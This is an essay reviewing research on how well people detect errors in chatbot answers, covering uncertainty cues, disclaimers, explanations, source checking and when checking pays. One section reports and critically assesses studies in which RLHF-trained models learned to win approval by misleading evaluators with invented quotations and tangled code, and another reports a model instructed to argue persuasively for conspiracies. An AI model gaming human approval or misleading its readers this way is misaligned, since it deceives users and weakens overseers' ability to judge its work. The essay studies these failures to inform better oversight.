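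People clearly respond to such wording, so its value depends on whether the model expresses doubt about the answers that need checking. Kelly and colleagues found that current models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in only 7% to 39% of their failed answers, depending on the developer. Most mistakes would therefore come without a warning, and readers might take that as a sign that the answer is right.

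Another method is to highlight the words to which the model gave a low probability. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested this with 400 people, who answered logic questions from the American law school admission test or estimated the number of objects in a picture. Everyone answered first, then saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong half the time. On the logic questions, highlighting made people more likely to keep their own answer when the advice was wrong. They also seemed to take less of the good advice, though that drop could have been due to chance. Hiding the final answer, so that people had to work it out from the model's reasoning, had much the same effect. On the picture task, highlighting significantly reduced how often people fully adopted good advice.

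A low probability is an imperfect sign of a mistake. A model may give two synonyms low probabilities even when their shared meaning has a high probability, or it may give a high probability to a false date. Neither method significantly improved accuracy on either task. Across all conditions, people got 46.1% of the logic questions right after seeing the advice, but would have got 62.1% right if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's.

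Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) got a better result by having other models assess the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a rating and traffic light for each recommendation.

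According to the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered for the trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the program averaged the three ratings to set the colour of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, ratings of 95%, 95% and 40% would average 77% and turn the light red, even though two of the three models strongly supported the recommendation.

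Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the researchers assigned the cues at random and gave everyone the same recommendations, this result is stronger evidence for the arrangement view than a comparison between separate studies. It does not show which of the two cues helped.

The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong and a good model should make far fewer errors. If the cues had no effect when ChatGPT was right, an average gain of 7.6 points means a gain of 15.2 on the cases with planted errors. With a model that is wrong 5% of the time, that would raise the average score by only 0.8 points. A gain of 20 points on the wrong recommendations and a loss of 4.8 on the right ones would produce the same average in the trial, but would lower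 the average score by 3.6 points with the better model. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to spot than mistakes they would make themselves, and one of the three raters was GPT-5.1, from the same generation as the model giving the advice.

A contradiction is a more specific warning than a coloured light because it shows the reader what to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 people answer factual questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One participant asked whether Tesla had introduced its first car before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed the contradiction, questioned ChatGPT for three more rounds and reached the right answer.

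People in that study also used sources to catch errors. Of the 11 times they answered correctly despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT, they had checked a source in seven. But in four of the 30 cases where people checked sources, they still submitted ChatGPT's wrong answer. Kim and colleagues then ran a larger controlled experiment. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people detect AI errors, reports that people in that experiment relied less on wrong answers when sources or inconsistencies were present. Explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

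Dealing with inconsistencies takes people little time because they have to stop only when one appears. But when a model makes the same mistake every time, as the strongest models often do, there is no contradiction to show them. The false claim about the furniture chain's supplier was consistent with everything else in the answer. A link to the court filing would have been more useful there, provided the analyst opened it.

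### General disclaimers

Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is easy to add, but it appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't show users which ones to check. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a notice with 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three cases, choosing between two possible diagnoses, and then read advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the one they had not chosen. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

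The title overstates this result. The students rarely followed the advice even without a warning, so a warning could do little to reduce their reliance on it. Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, because the researchers had written each case to fit both diagnoses. The confidence interval included large effects in both directions.

Bo and colleagues found that a disclaimer reminding people to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem can sometimes help. On the logic questions, it was the only one of three aids that significantly improved the balance between following good advice and bad advice. People accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected fewer right ones. It did not significantly raise accuracy, and on the picture task it did not improve the balance. Each person answered only two questions of each kind, so the experiment could not show whether the effect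 would last. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a notice that never changes.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the aids they reviewed. They see more promise in describing where a particular AI tends to fail. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, such descriptions helped participants detect errors across three kinds of task. A note that the model often gets the order of events wrong would have given the bank analyst a reason to look up the date of the bankruptcy.

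## Can a reader tell a plausible wrong answer from a right one?

The case for pairing relies on checking an answer taking less effort than producing one. That is true of multiplying 83 by 97. But *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), an essay on research with AI agents, argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more concentration than writing it, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the author's logic before judging it. If so, a careful reviewer saves no time however good the model is. The reviewer could instead run the script on a few cases with known results, which is quick but tests only those cases.

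### What the check requires

| What the reader needs | Example | Effort | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mechanical test | Running a program on known cases | Low once the test exists | Mistakes that the test does not cover |
| A source | Opening the court filing to find a date | Minutes if the reader knows where to look, otherwise hours | A real source that does not support the claim |
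| Knowledge the reader wanted from the model | Judging whether debt hurt a retailer more than its late start online | Learning the subject or asking an expert | Most plausible errors |

A single answer can need all of these. In the bank analyst's case, the analyst can check the date of the bankruptcy against the filing, and a program could compare that date with the supplier's last delivery. Ranking the causes requires knowledge of retailing that the analyst had hoped to get from the model. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials, uses the term "judgement burden" for the expertise and effort learners need to tell usable AI output from unusable output before they can learn from it. The burden is heaviest for weaker students, who have the most to learn.

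The length of an answer is a poor guide to how much effort it takes to check. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that a brief reply may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess.

Readers also have to decide which parts to check. *The Checking Problem* (2026) estimated how much of an AI tool's output a regulated firm must review to keep errors within a set tolerance. With a plain tool, the firm had to review all of it, because nothing showed the reviewer what was safe to skip. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence reduced the share to 49%, and the tolerance held on new data in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool check its own work reduced the share to 44%, but that was the only version to exceed the tolerance. Estimates that used hindsight about which answers were wrong understated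 the work by a factor of about 2.7. Checking may look easier afterwards because the reader then knows where the mistakes were.

### Why a good story is hard to check

Many answers are narratives in which each claim gives a reason to expect the next, and a reader tends to judge them by whether the parts fit together. The analyst's third cause fitted, since a supplier might well abandon a chain that was deep in debt. But the order of events was wrong, and a reader couldn't have detected this by checking the fit, because the supplier's departure would have fitted just as well after the bankruptcy.

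Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that added detail can make a story seem more likely even though it makes the story less likely. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break. The average estimates were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for both events. The two together can't be more likely than the break alone, because the break happens whenever both do. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by giving it a cause.

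The same rule applies to a long answer from a chatbot. Suppose it contains twelve independent claims, each 95% likely to be true. The chance that all twelve are true is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or about 54%. To raise that chance to 95%, each claim would have to be about 99.6% likely to be true. If the claims are not independent, the chance of a flawless answer can range from 40%, when no two errors ever occur together, to 95%, when the errors always occur together. If exactly one of the twelve claims is false, a reader who checks three at random has only a 25% chance of finding it.

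People can also take the ease of reading a statement as a sign that it is true. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. Participants judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, but not the hard-to-read ones. The experiment varied the colour of the text, so it is only indirect evidence about smooth prose.

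These weaknesses matter more because a language model can be persuasive even when it is wrong. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,996 Americans each talked to a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. It changed average belief substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth, and people rated it as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. Arguments against the theories did produce more of the large changes in belief. A later correction could also undo the effect of the false arguments, though it had to come from outside the conversation.

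### When an explanation helps

Chatbots usually give reasons with their answers. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that such explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let the reader verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. A person who has to say whether a path leads to the exit would normally need to search the whole maze. If an AI says yes and draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. If the AI only reports that its answer depended mostly on the upper left corner, the person still has to solve the maze, even if that report is accurate.

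Even with the drawn path, a reader can't always tell whether the AI's answer is right. If the path crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the answer may still be right because another path might exist. The same explanation is also useless if the question is slightly different. If the AI is asked which of three exits is nearest, a path to the one it picks doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld expect people to benefit in that case only if the AI draws the shortest path to all three.

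Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, the person and the AI together beat either one alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but the AI's answer and confidence score had also produced a gain without any explanation. The results were already published when Fok and Weld sorted them, and it is not always obvious whether an explanation allows verification. They counted written reasons for answers about long documents as unverifiable in one study but verifiable in another, where people could question the AI. Someone sorting the studies without knowing the results might have classified some of them differently.

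Their theory also explains why the same kind of explanation can work for one question and fail for another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia is enough to show where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to show that the review is favourable, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. The reader must also know enough to recognise a correct solution, which in the maze means knowing that paths can't cross walls.

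### An early test with fact-checking

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with sources as aids to judging claims. Eighty people each judged 20 claims, half of them false, that other people had written from Wikipedia to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. Three other groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), or both. A fifth group saw ChatGPT's case for each claim beside its case against. The verdicts in ChatGPT's ordinary explanations were right for 78% of the claims.

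| What people saw with the claim | Right when ChatGPT was right | Right when ChatGPT was wrong | Right overall | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 59% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 73% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | about 77% (calculated) | 2.7 |
| Cases for and against | 73% | 56% | about 69% (calculated) | – |

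People who read explanations were as accurate overall as people who read the passages, and took less than half the time. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. No group was more accurate than ChatGPT itself, at 78%.

The experiment also provides a small comparison between checking an answer and producing one. People who had the passages but no verdict from ChatGPT took 2.5 minutes to work out the answer themselves. People who could check ChatGPT's explanation against the same passages took 2.7 minutes and were not significantly more accurate. Explanations saved time only for people who had no passages to check them against. The comparison favours producing, because writing "true" or "false" takes almost no time. With a ten-page report, starting from a draft would at least save typing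 time.

People who rejected a wrong explanation without seeing the passages had most often noticed that it contradicted itself (41% of cases). For example, ChatGPT had called a claim false while listing facts that supported it.

### What the model's confidence reveals and its prose conceals

A language model's probabilities contain some information about which of its answers are wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that information reaches the reader. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People saw the model's explanations but not its probabilities.

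The researchers scored both sides by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

| Model | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of people reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

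Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers had chosen questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and most readers did not know the subjects. The result is therefore a fair test of how well people can judge an answer just by reading it, but not of how well they would do if they could look things up.

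In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", though the difference may be due to chance. People did respond sensibly to phrases like "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's real confidence, readers were better at telling which answers were right. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Knowing that an answer is doubtful does not tell a reader which answer is right. When people overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

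Honest wording about uncertainty also helps a reader only as far as the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that this separation, measured by AUC, is between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its example, a model that is wrong on 25% of questions withholds its least certain answers until only 5% of the rest are wrong, which means discarding more than half of its right answers. Out of 100 answers, the reader would be left with about 37 of the 75 right ones and two wrong ones.

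### Whether better models are easier to check

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) define error verifiability as how well a model's stated reasons let a reader judge whether its answer is right. To measure it, they sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it correctly before seeing the reasons. The score is the share of correct judgements after raters see the reasons, averaged across the four groups. A rater who accepts every answer gets 100% on the two groups of right answers and 0% on the other two, for a score of 50%.

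In a test with 19 undergraduates and 40 competition-style mathematics problems, the students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them. The sample is too small to read much into that drop. The students could work on the problems themselves, so the explanations had little to add.

Zhu and colleagues then used three language models as raters, whose judgements agreed moderately well with the students'. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to have lower verifiability scores, mainly because raters missed more of their mistakes. A similar drop occurred during the training of a single model, Tulu 3.1. Some of its wrong answers to school arithmetic problems fooled the raters when shown without the reasons. When the raters saw the reasons, they caught 71.7% of these wrong answers from the version before training on preferred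 answers and 60.2% from the version after it.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes wrong answers more fluent and so removes clues that they are wrong. Another possible cause is that a more accurate model gets the easy problems right, so its remaining mistakes are on harder problems and would be harder to spot however they were written. Their score only partly accounts for difficulty, by separating out the answers that raters judged correctly without seeing the reasons. Either explanation is a problem for the reader, but only the first could be fixed by training the model differently.

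Their attempts to improve the scores fit Fok and Weld's argument better than the comparison of models does. Rewriting the reasons in simpler, more formal or more structured language had no reliable effect. In mathematics, scores rose by 2 to 8 points when a program compared the answer with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. That did not work reliably for factual questions, but scores there rose by 3 to 9 points when a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones in the text. New information helped, but it was only as good as its source, and a stronger model may share the weaker one's mistakes.

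### Arguments for and against

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. The participants knew some science but not enough to solve the problems easily. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

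| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

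The last column measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones. In Palod and colleagues' figures, the full reasoning did as well on this as the two-sided explanation, although they conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped. They define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and that share was highest (47.3%) among people who saw no explanation. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap between two groups would need to be about 14 points to be clearly more than chance, and the largest gap, between one-sided and two-sided explanations, was 11 points.

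Still, Si and colleagues found the same trade-off three years earlier with a different model. Seeing both sides made people reject more wrong answers, but also more right ones. As with cognitive forcing, the benefit shrinks as the model improves. At the rejection rates in the exam experiment, two-sided explanations lead to more correct judgements only if the model is right less than about 64% of the time. The limit is 60% at the rates in the fact-checking experiment. For a model that is right 95% of the time, two-sided explanations would help only where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

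### Training on approval

A 2024 experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, seemed to show that ordinary training makes models better at fooling people. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They build a second program, the reward model, to predict which answers people will approve, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted approval. The experiment applied RLHF to small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests.

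The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and ten programming students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. Training the models barely changed how often they were right, but the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another. For wrong programs, acceptance rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the models were trained, so they were not making less effort.

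The trained model invented more convincing quotations and kept to one side of the argument, while the earlier version sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained model's programs were also more tangled, so students stopped reading them and relied on tests. Its wrong programs could pass every test a student wrote, whereas those from the earlier version usually failed the first.

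Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later inspected the code. The training program had cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer, and the reward model received none of the story. A model trained this way can learn to sound right but not to be right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the cut stories, accuracy stayed near chance, though the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy.

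The critics repeated only one version of the reading task, and did not repeat the study with human readers. They also found cut-off text in the programming task, but would be surprised if it explained most of the effect. Wen's team defends the set-up as realistic, because people with little time can't check a long document either, in a reply printed with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*.

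The experiment is therefore weak evidence for its main claim, that standard training produces misleading models. The readers' mistakes were real, however, and the two sets of results together suggest that training goes wrong when the reward model, like a reader, can't check the answer. Training rewarded the right answer when the reward model had the story, but could reward only an argument that sounded good when it didn't. Developers who ask raters to judge answers they can't verify may create the same problem, even if they don't cut any text.

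*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that the share of a model's responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80% after RLHF. On a benchmark about selling products, the model also used unverified claims, empty rhetoric, vague wording and true but misleading statements more often.

### Mathematics, where a computer can check

Checking an answer is easiest, compared with producing one, when a machine can do all the checking. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. A person reading one line a second without a break would need more than eleven days to read a million-line proof, and would still have to understand it. With Lean, nobody has to read the proof to know that its steps are valid.

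Lean rejects a false step in a proof, however persuasive the proof is. People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points with a real part of one half. A formal version that omitted the negative even numbers would be false. One that defined the function wrongly might be true and easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof. So people have to read the statement and the definitions behind it carefully, but these are usually much shorter than a long proof.

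To check a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose, someone has to follow the argument. A plus in place of a minus is easy to miss, and every later step can follow correctly from it. The proof assistant Lean will reject a proof step with the wrong sign, but if the error is in the theorem's statement, Lean may accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) argues that verification has become the slow step, since AI can now write papers much faster than people can referee them. For prose proofs, it proposes OSVerify, an AI reviewer designed to reject as many wrong proofs as possible while rejecting no more than a small, fixed share of right ones (a minimum keep rate, in the terms used for human reviewers). Strictness matters especially in mathematics because accepting one false lemma can invalidate every later proof that depends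 on it.

Few everyday questions can be written in Lean, and nobody can prove why a furniture chain failed. But people can sometimes find part of a question that has a definite answer they can check. Deciding whether the supplier caused the bankruptcy takes judgement, but checking whether it left before the filing takes only two dates, and the answer was enough to rule out the analyst's third cause.

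### An experiment for ordinary questions

None of these experiments compares checking an answer with producing one on the questions people usually ask a chatbot. To do so, researchers could collect real questions and a current model's unaltered answers, then have experts with plenty of time and full access to sources decide which answers are right. Before the trial, other raters would sort the questions by whether checking the answer requires a mechanical test, a source, or knowledge the asker probably lacks.

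The researchers would then assign people at random to one of three groups. The first group would answer the questions from sources, without the model. The second would check the model's answers against the same sources, and the third would judge those answers only by reading them. Everyone would have to do the assigned job, because whether people choose to check is a separate question. The researchers would record the time each person took, the accuracy of the final answers, and the keep and repair rates of the two groups that saw the model's answers.

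The study would need to be large, because good models make few mistakes. If the model is right 95% of the time, 400 people who each check 20 answers will see only about 400 wrong ones in total. The margin of error on the repair rate would then be about five percentage points either way, or somewhat more because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. Measuring the rate separately for the three kinds of question would take about 1,200 people in each group that sees the model's answers. Planting extra mistakes would reduce the number of people needed, but it might make them more suspicious than they would be of the real model.

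For a given kind of question, checking a model's answer would count as easier than answering from scratch if people who checked against sources were at least as accurate and took less time. The result is hardest to predict for questions where people want the model to supply the knowledge. Checking those answers properly may take as long as finding them, and the model would then save people the writing but not the research.

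## When do people bother to check?

A person who could find an error in a model's answer may still decide not to look for one. Checking takes time, a good model is usually right, and the person can't know in advance which answers are wrong. Skipping the check may therefore be a sensible way to save effort or a failure to use judgement. To tell which, we need to know when a check is worth making.

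### When a check pays

A check pays when

chance of error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose an undetected error causes 100 minutes of extra work later, and a four-minute check finds half of all errors. If the model is right 90% of the time, the check saves an average of five minutes of later work (0.10 × 0.5 × 100), so it is worth making. At 98% accuracy, it saves only one minute and isn't worth the four minutes it takes.

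| Model accuracy | Average saving from a check | Cost of the check | Errors left without checking | Errors left after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 10% | 5% |
| 92% | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 8% | 4% |
| 98% | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 2% | 1% |

Someone who stops checking after switching from the weakest of these models to the best still ends up with fewer errors (2% instead of 5%), so less checking doesn't by itself show that people are doing worse work.

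The rule can also lead to different decisions for different answers. The reviewer described earlier senses something wrong in 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. With the 98% accurate model, an answer that seems suspicious has a 27% chance of being wrong, so checking it saves about 13 minutes. Checking an answer that seems fine saves only a few seconds. A reviewer like this should check only the few answers that seem suspicious, so it's important to know what arouses suspicion.

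People have less reason to check when someone else bears the loss. At the bank, an error in the analyst's memo mostly wastes the time of the staff who question other borrowers about their suppliers. If only ten of the 100 lost minutes fall on the analyst, checking the 90% accurate model takes the analyst four minutes and saves them half a minute on average. The check is still worthwhile for the bank as a whole. Large losses can also justify checking a very accurate model. If an error wastes 1,000 minutes, checking the 98% accurate model saves ten minutes on average.

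### What workers say they do

People don't know the true chance of error, so they act on their own estimate of it. Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers for examples of using generative AI at work and whether they had thought critically each time. The workers gave 936 usable examples and reported critical thinking in 555 of them, or 59%.

Workers rated their confidence on five-point scales. After adjusting for other factors, each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task was associated with half the odds of critical thinking. For example, a 60% chance of thinking critically would fall to about 43%. Each extra point of confidence in doing the task without AI was associated with about 30% higher odds. General trust in AI made no clear difference after adjusting for confidence in the particular task.

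The workers also explained why they had not thought critically, or what got in the way. Their reasons fit the terms of the rule quite well, although Lee and colleagues did not analyse them this way.

| Part of the rule | Reason | Workers who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | They trusted the AI with the task | 83 |
| Chance that the check finds it | They lacked the knowledge to inspect the answer, or had similar difficulties | 58 |
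| Loss avoided | The task was trivial | 55 |
| Cost of the check | They had no time | 44 |
| Who bears the loss | Checking was not their job | 11 |

One sales representative had a daily quota to meet, so they used AI to save time and had little time to think about the result. A marketing writer left the checking to another part of the team. That is reasonable if the others do check, but they may assume the writer already has.

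These reports rely on what participants remember doing. They may not remember accepting an answer without thought as a decision, and may not consider habitual checking to be critical thinking. The researchers also gave them examples of critical thinking beforehand, which helped them understand the question but may have encouraged them to see critical thinking in their own work.

The correlation also can't show that confidence in AI makes people think less. Easy tasks could produce both high confidence and little need for checking, and a worker may be confident because past checks turned up no errors. The survey didn't measure whether the AI's answers were right, so it can't show whether workers who checked less were making a mistake.

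### Recording the checks

For *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page. The answer was right on about half of the questions, chosen at random. People could click a button to open a web search, or use any other site or chatbot. A browser extension logged the addresses of the pages they visited.

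Most people either checked everything or checked nothing. 82 people visited an ordinary website (not a chatbot or AI summary) for all six questions, and 63 never did. If everyone had tossed a coin to decide whether to check each answer, each group would have had only about three people. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no detectable difference to whether people checked its answer. The reviewer in the example, by contrast, would have concentrated on checking the errors.

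People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit an ordinary website. But the researchers measured trust after the questions, and someone who had just caught the chatbot in several errors would probably report less trust. Checking may therefore have lowered trust, which would explain part of the link.

The researchers also randomly assigned some people a warm chatbot, which used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!" Its users were about as likely to check as users of the neutral one, but when the chatbot was wrong, their odds of choosing its answer were about twice as high. The true figure could be anywhere from slightly higher to almost four times as high. This suggests that a friendly tone can affect which source people choose when sources disagree, even if it doesn't stop them from checking.

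Visiting more ordinary websites did not make people more accurate. The researchers had picked questions on which search results conflict and used a common wrong answer from those results as the chatbot's error, so a quick search was unlikely to reveal it. For example, one question asked which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins did so in 2001, but many websites credit Asian elephants, which did so in 2006. People who tended to use other AI tools were more accurate, but the same person did no better on questions where they used more of them.

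At most ten pence depended on each answer, which is 29 seconds' pay at the study's rate of £12.50 an hour. For someone who knew that half of the answers were wrong, even a perfect check would have been worth only about 14 seconds' pay. Money can't explain why 72% of participants still looked at another source at least once. They may have inferred from the search button and the recording of their browsing that the researchers expected them to check. Most people who opened the survey left after reading about the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

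### When the check takes one click

If effort were the main obstacle, almost everyone should make a check that takes a second. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested this, as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. They had 477 people each choose a sample question for an AI health assistant, which gave a false answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

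Some people saw only the answer, and others also saw a small icon warning that it might be wrong. A third group could click a button to find out whether evidence supported the answer, and a fourth had to click it before continuing. Nearly half of the people who had the choice clicked it. Trust fell only among people who clicked. The icon alone did not reduce trust, and neither had the general disclaimers in earlier experiments.

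People who chose to click may already have been more doubtful, so requiring the click is a better test of the check's effect. Because the assistant was wrong every time, the experiment can't show whether people click more often on false answers than on true ones. But it does show that making a check easy isn't enough to get everyone to use it.

Participants believed they were helping to test a new product, so they had little to lose by accepting a false answer. A patient deciding on treatment would have far more reason to check. People respond to incentives. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, payment and feedback together more than doubled how often people rejected wrong advice.

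More conversational answers also seemed more credible to people, even when the claims were absurd. Such answers could make errors seem less likely and checking less worthwhile, but McVerry does not report whether they reduced clicking.

### What arouses suspicion

A reason to check an answer and the ability to do so help little if the person never thinks to ask whether it is true. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research relevant to AI advisers that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's chatbot or an employer's help system. People usually consult these advisers to get something done, and seldom ask whether what they read is true unless something prompts them.

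People may check an answer because it is implausible, contradicts itself or conflicts with what they know. They may also check because they have learned to be careful with certain types of content, such as numbers, policy terms, medical guidance and citations, however sensible they look. People are likely to catch a plausible error only for this second reason. But none of the studies in the review compared types of content, so we don't know whether people doubt a citation more than an ordinary description.

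Blanchard and colleagues also point out that most experiments record only whether people followed the advice. A person might doubt an answer without checking it, check it without finding the error, or reject it without checking. The remedy differs in each case. Better sources help someone who tries to check and fails, but not someone who never doubted the answer.

People may be less likely to doubt a chatbot that carries an organisation's name, especially if it is marketed as reliable. If the chatbot makes an error, the customer bears the cost unless the law makes the organisation pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Having to pay for errors gives an organisation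 a reason to prevent them and to make checking easier.

### Answers that confirm a belief

When an answer agrees with what a person already thinks, no conflict arises to make them suspicious. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people failed to check search results that fitted their beliefs.

This makes some sense. Suppose a person gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right, a model gets 80% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, they will agree on 62 and be wrong on six of those, so a shared answer has about a 10% chance of being wrong. When they disagree, the model has a 37% chance of being wrong. In the four-minute example, checking saves about five minutes when they agree and 18 when they disagree, so someone with limited time should check the disagreements first.

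The reasoning fails when the person and the model share a mistake. Another of Yazan and colleagues' questions was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito. Many people know that mosquitoes cause more human deaths than other animals, so this answer sounds right. But mosquitoes kill by spreading disease, and the question was about one animal. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress of Nepal and northern India. Across all six questions, people who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong.

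A model's agreement is also weak evidence if the person mentioned their belief in the request, like the doctors who showed GPT-4 their own diagnoses first. And confirming one claim can make the next seem more credible, as it did for the bank analyst.

### Doubting the answer and asking the model again

Some people become suspicious but then check in a way that can't establish whether the answer is right. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues logged the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people who used a GPT-4 chatbot to rank items for survival on the moon and in a desert, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted an incorrect ranking in the survival task, 11 errors in the summary and 20 in the travel advice. They measured over-reliance by how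 far these errors affected people's final work.

The researchers used a program to group similar stretches of activity, then looked for groups with unusually high or low over-reliance. On the travel task, people in the high groups copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and did not edit the text. Those in the low groups copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text. Some of them also read the task carefully before turning to the model, a pattern that never appeared in the high groups.

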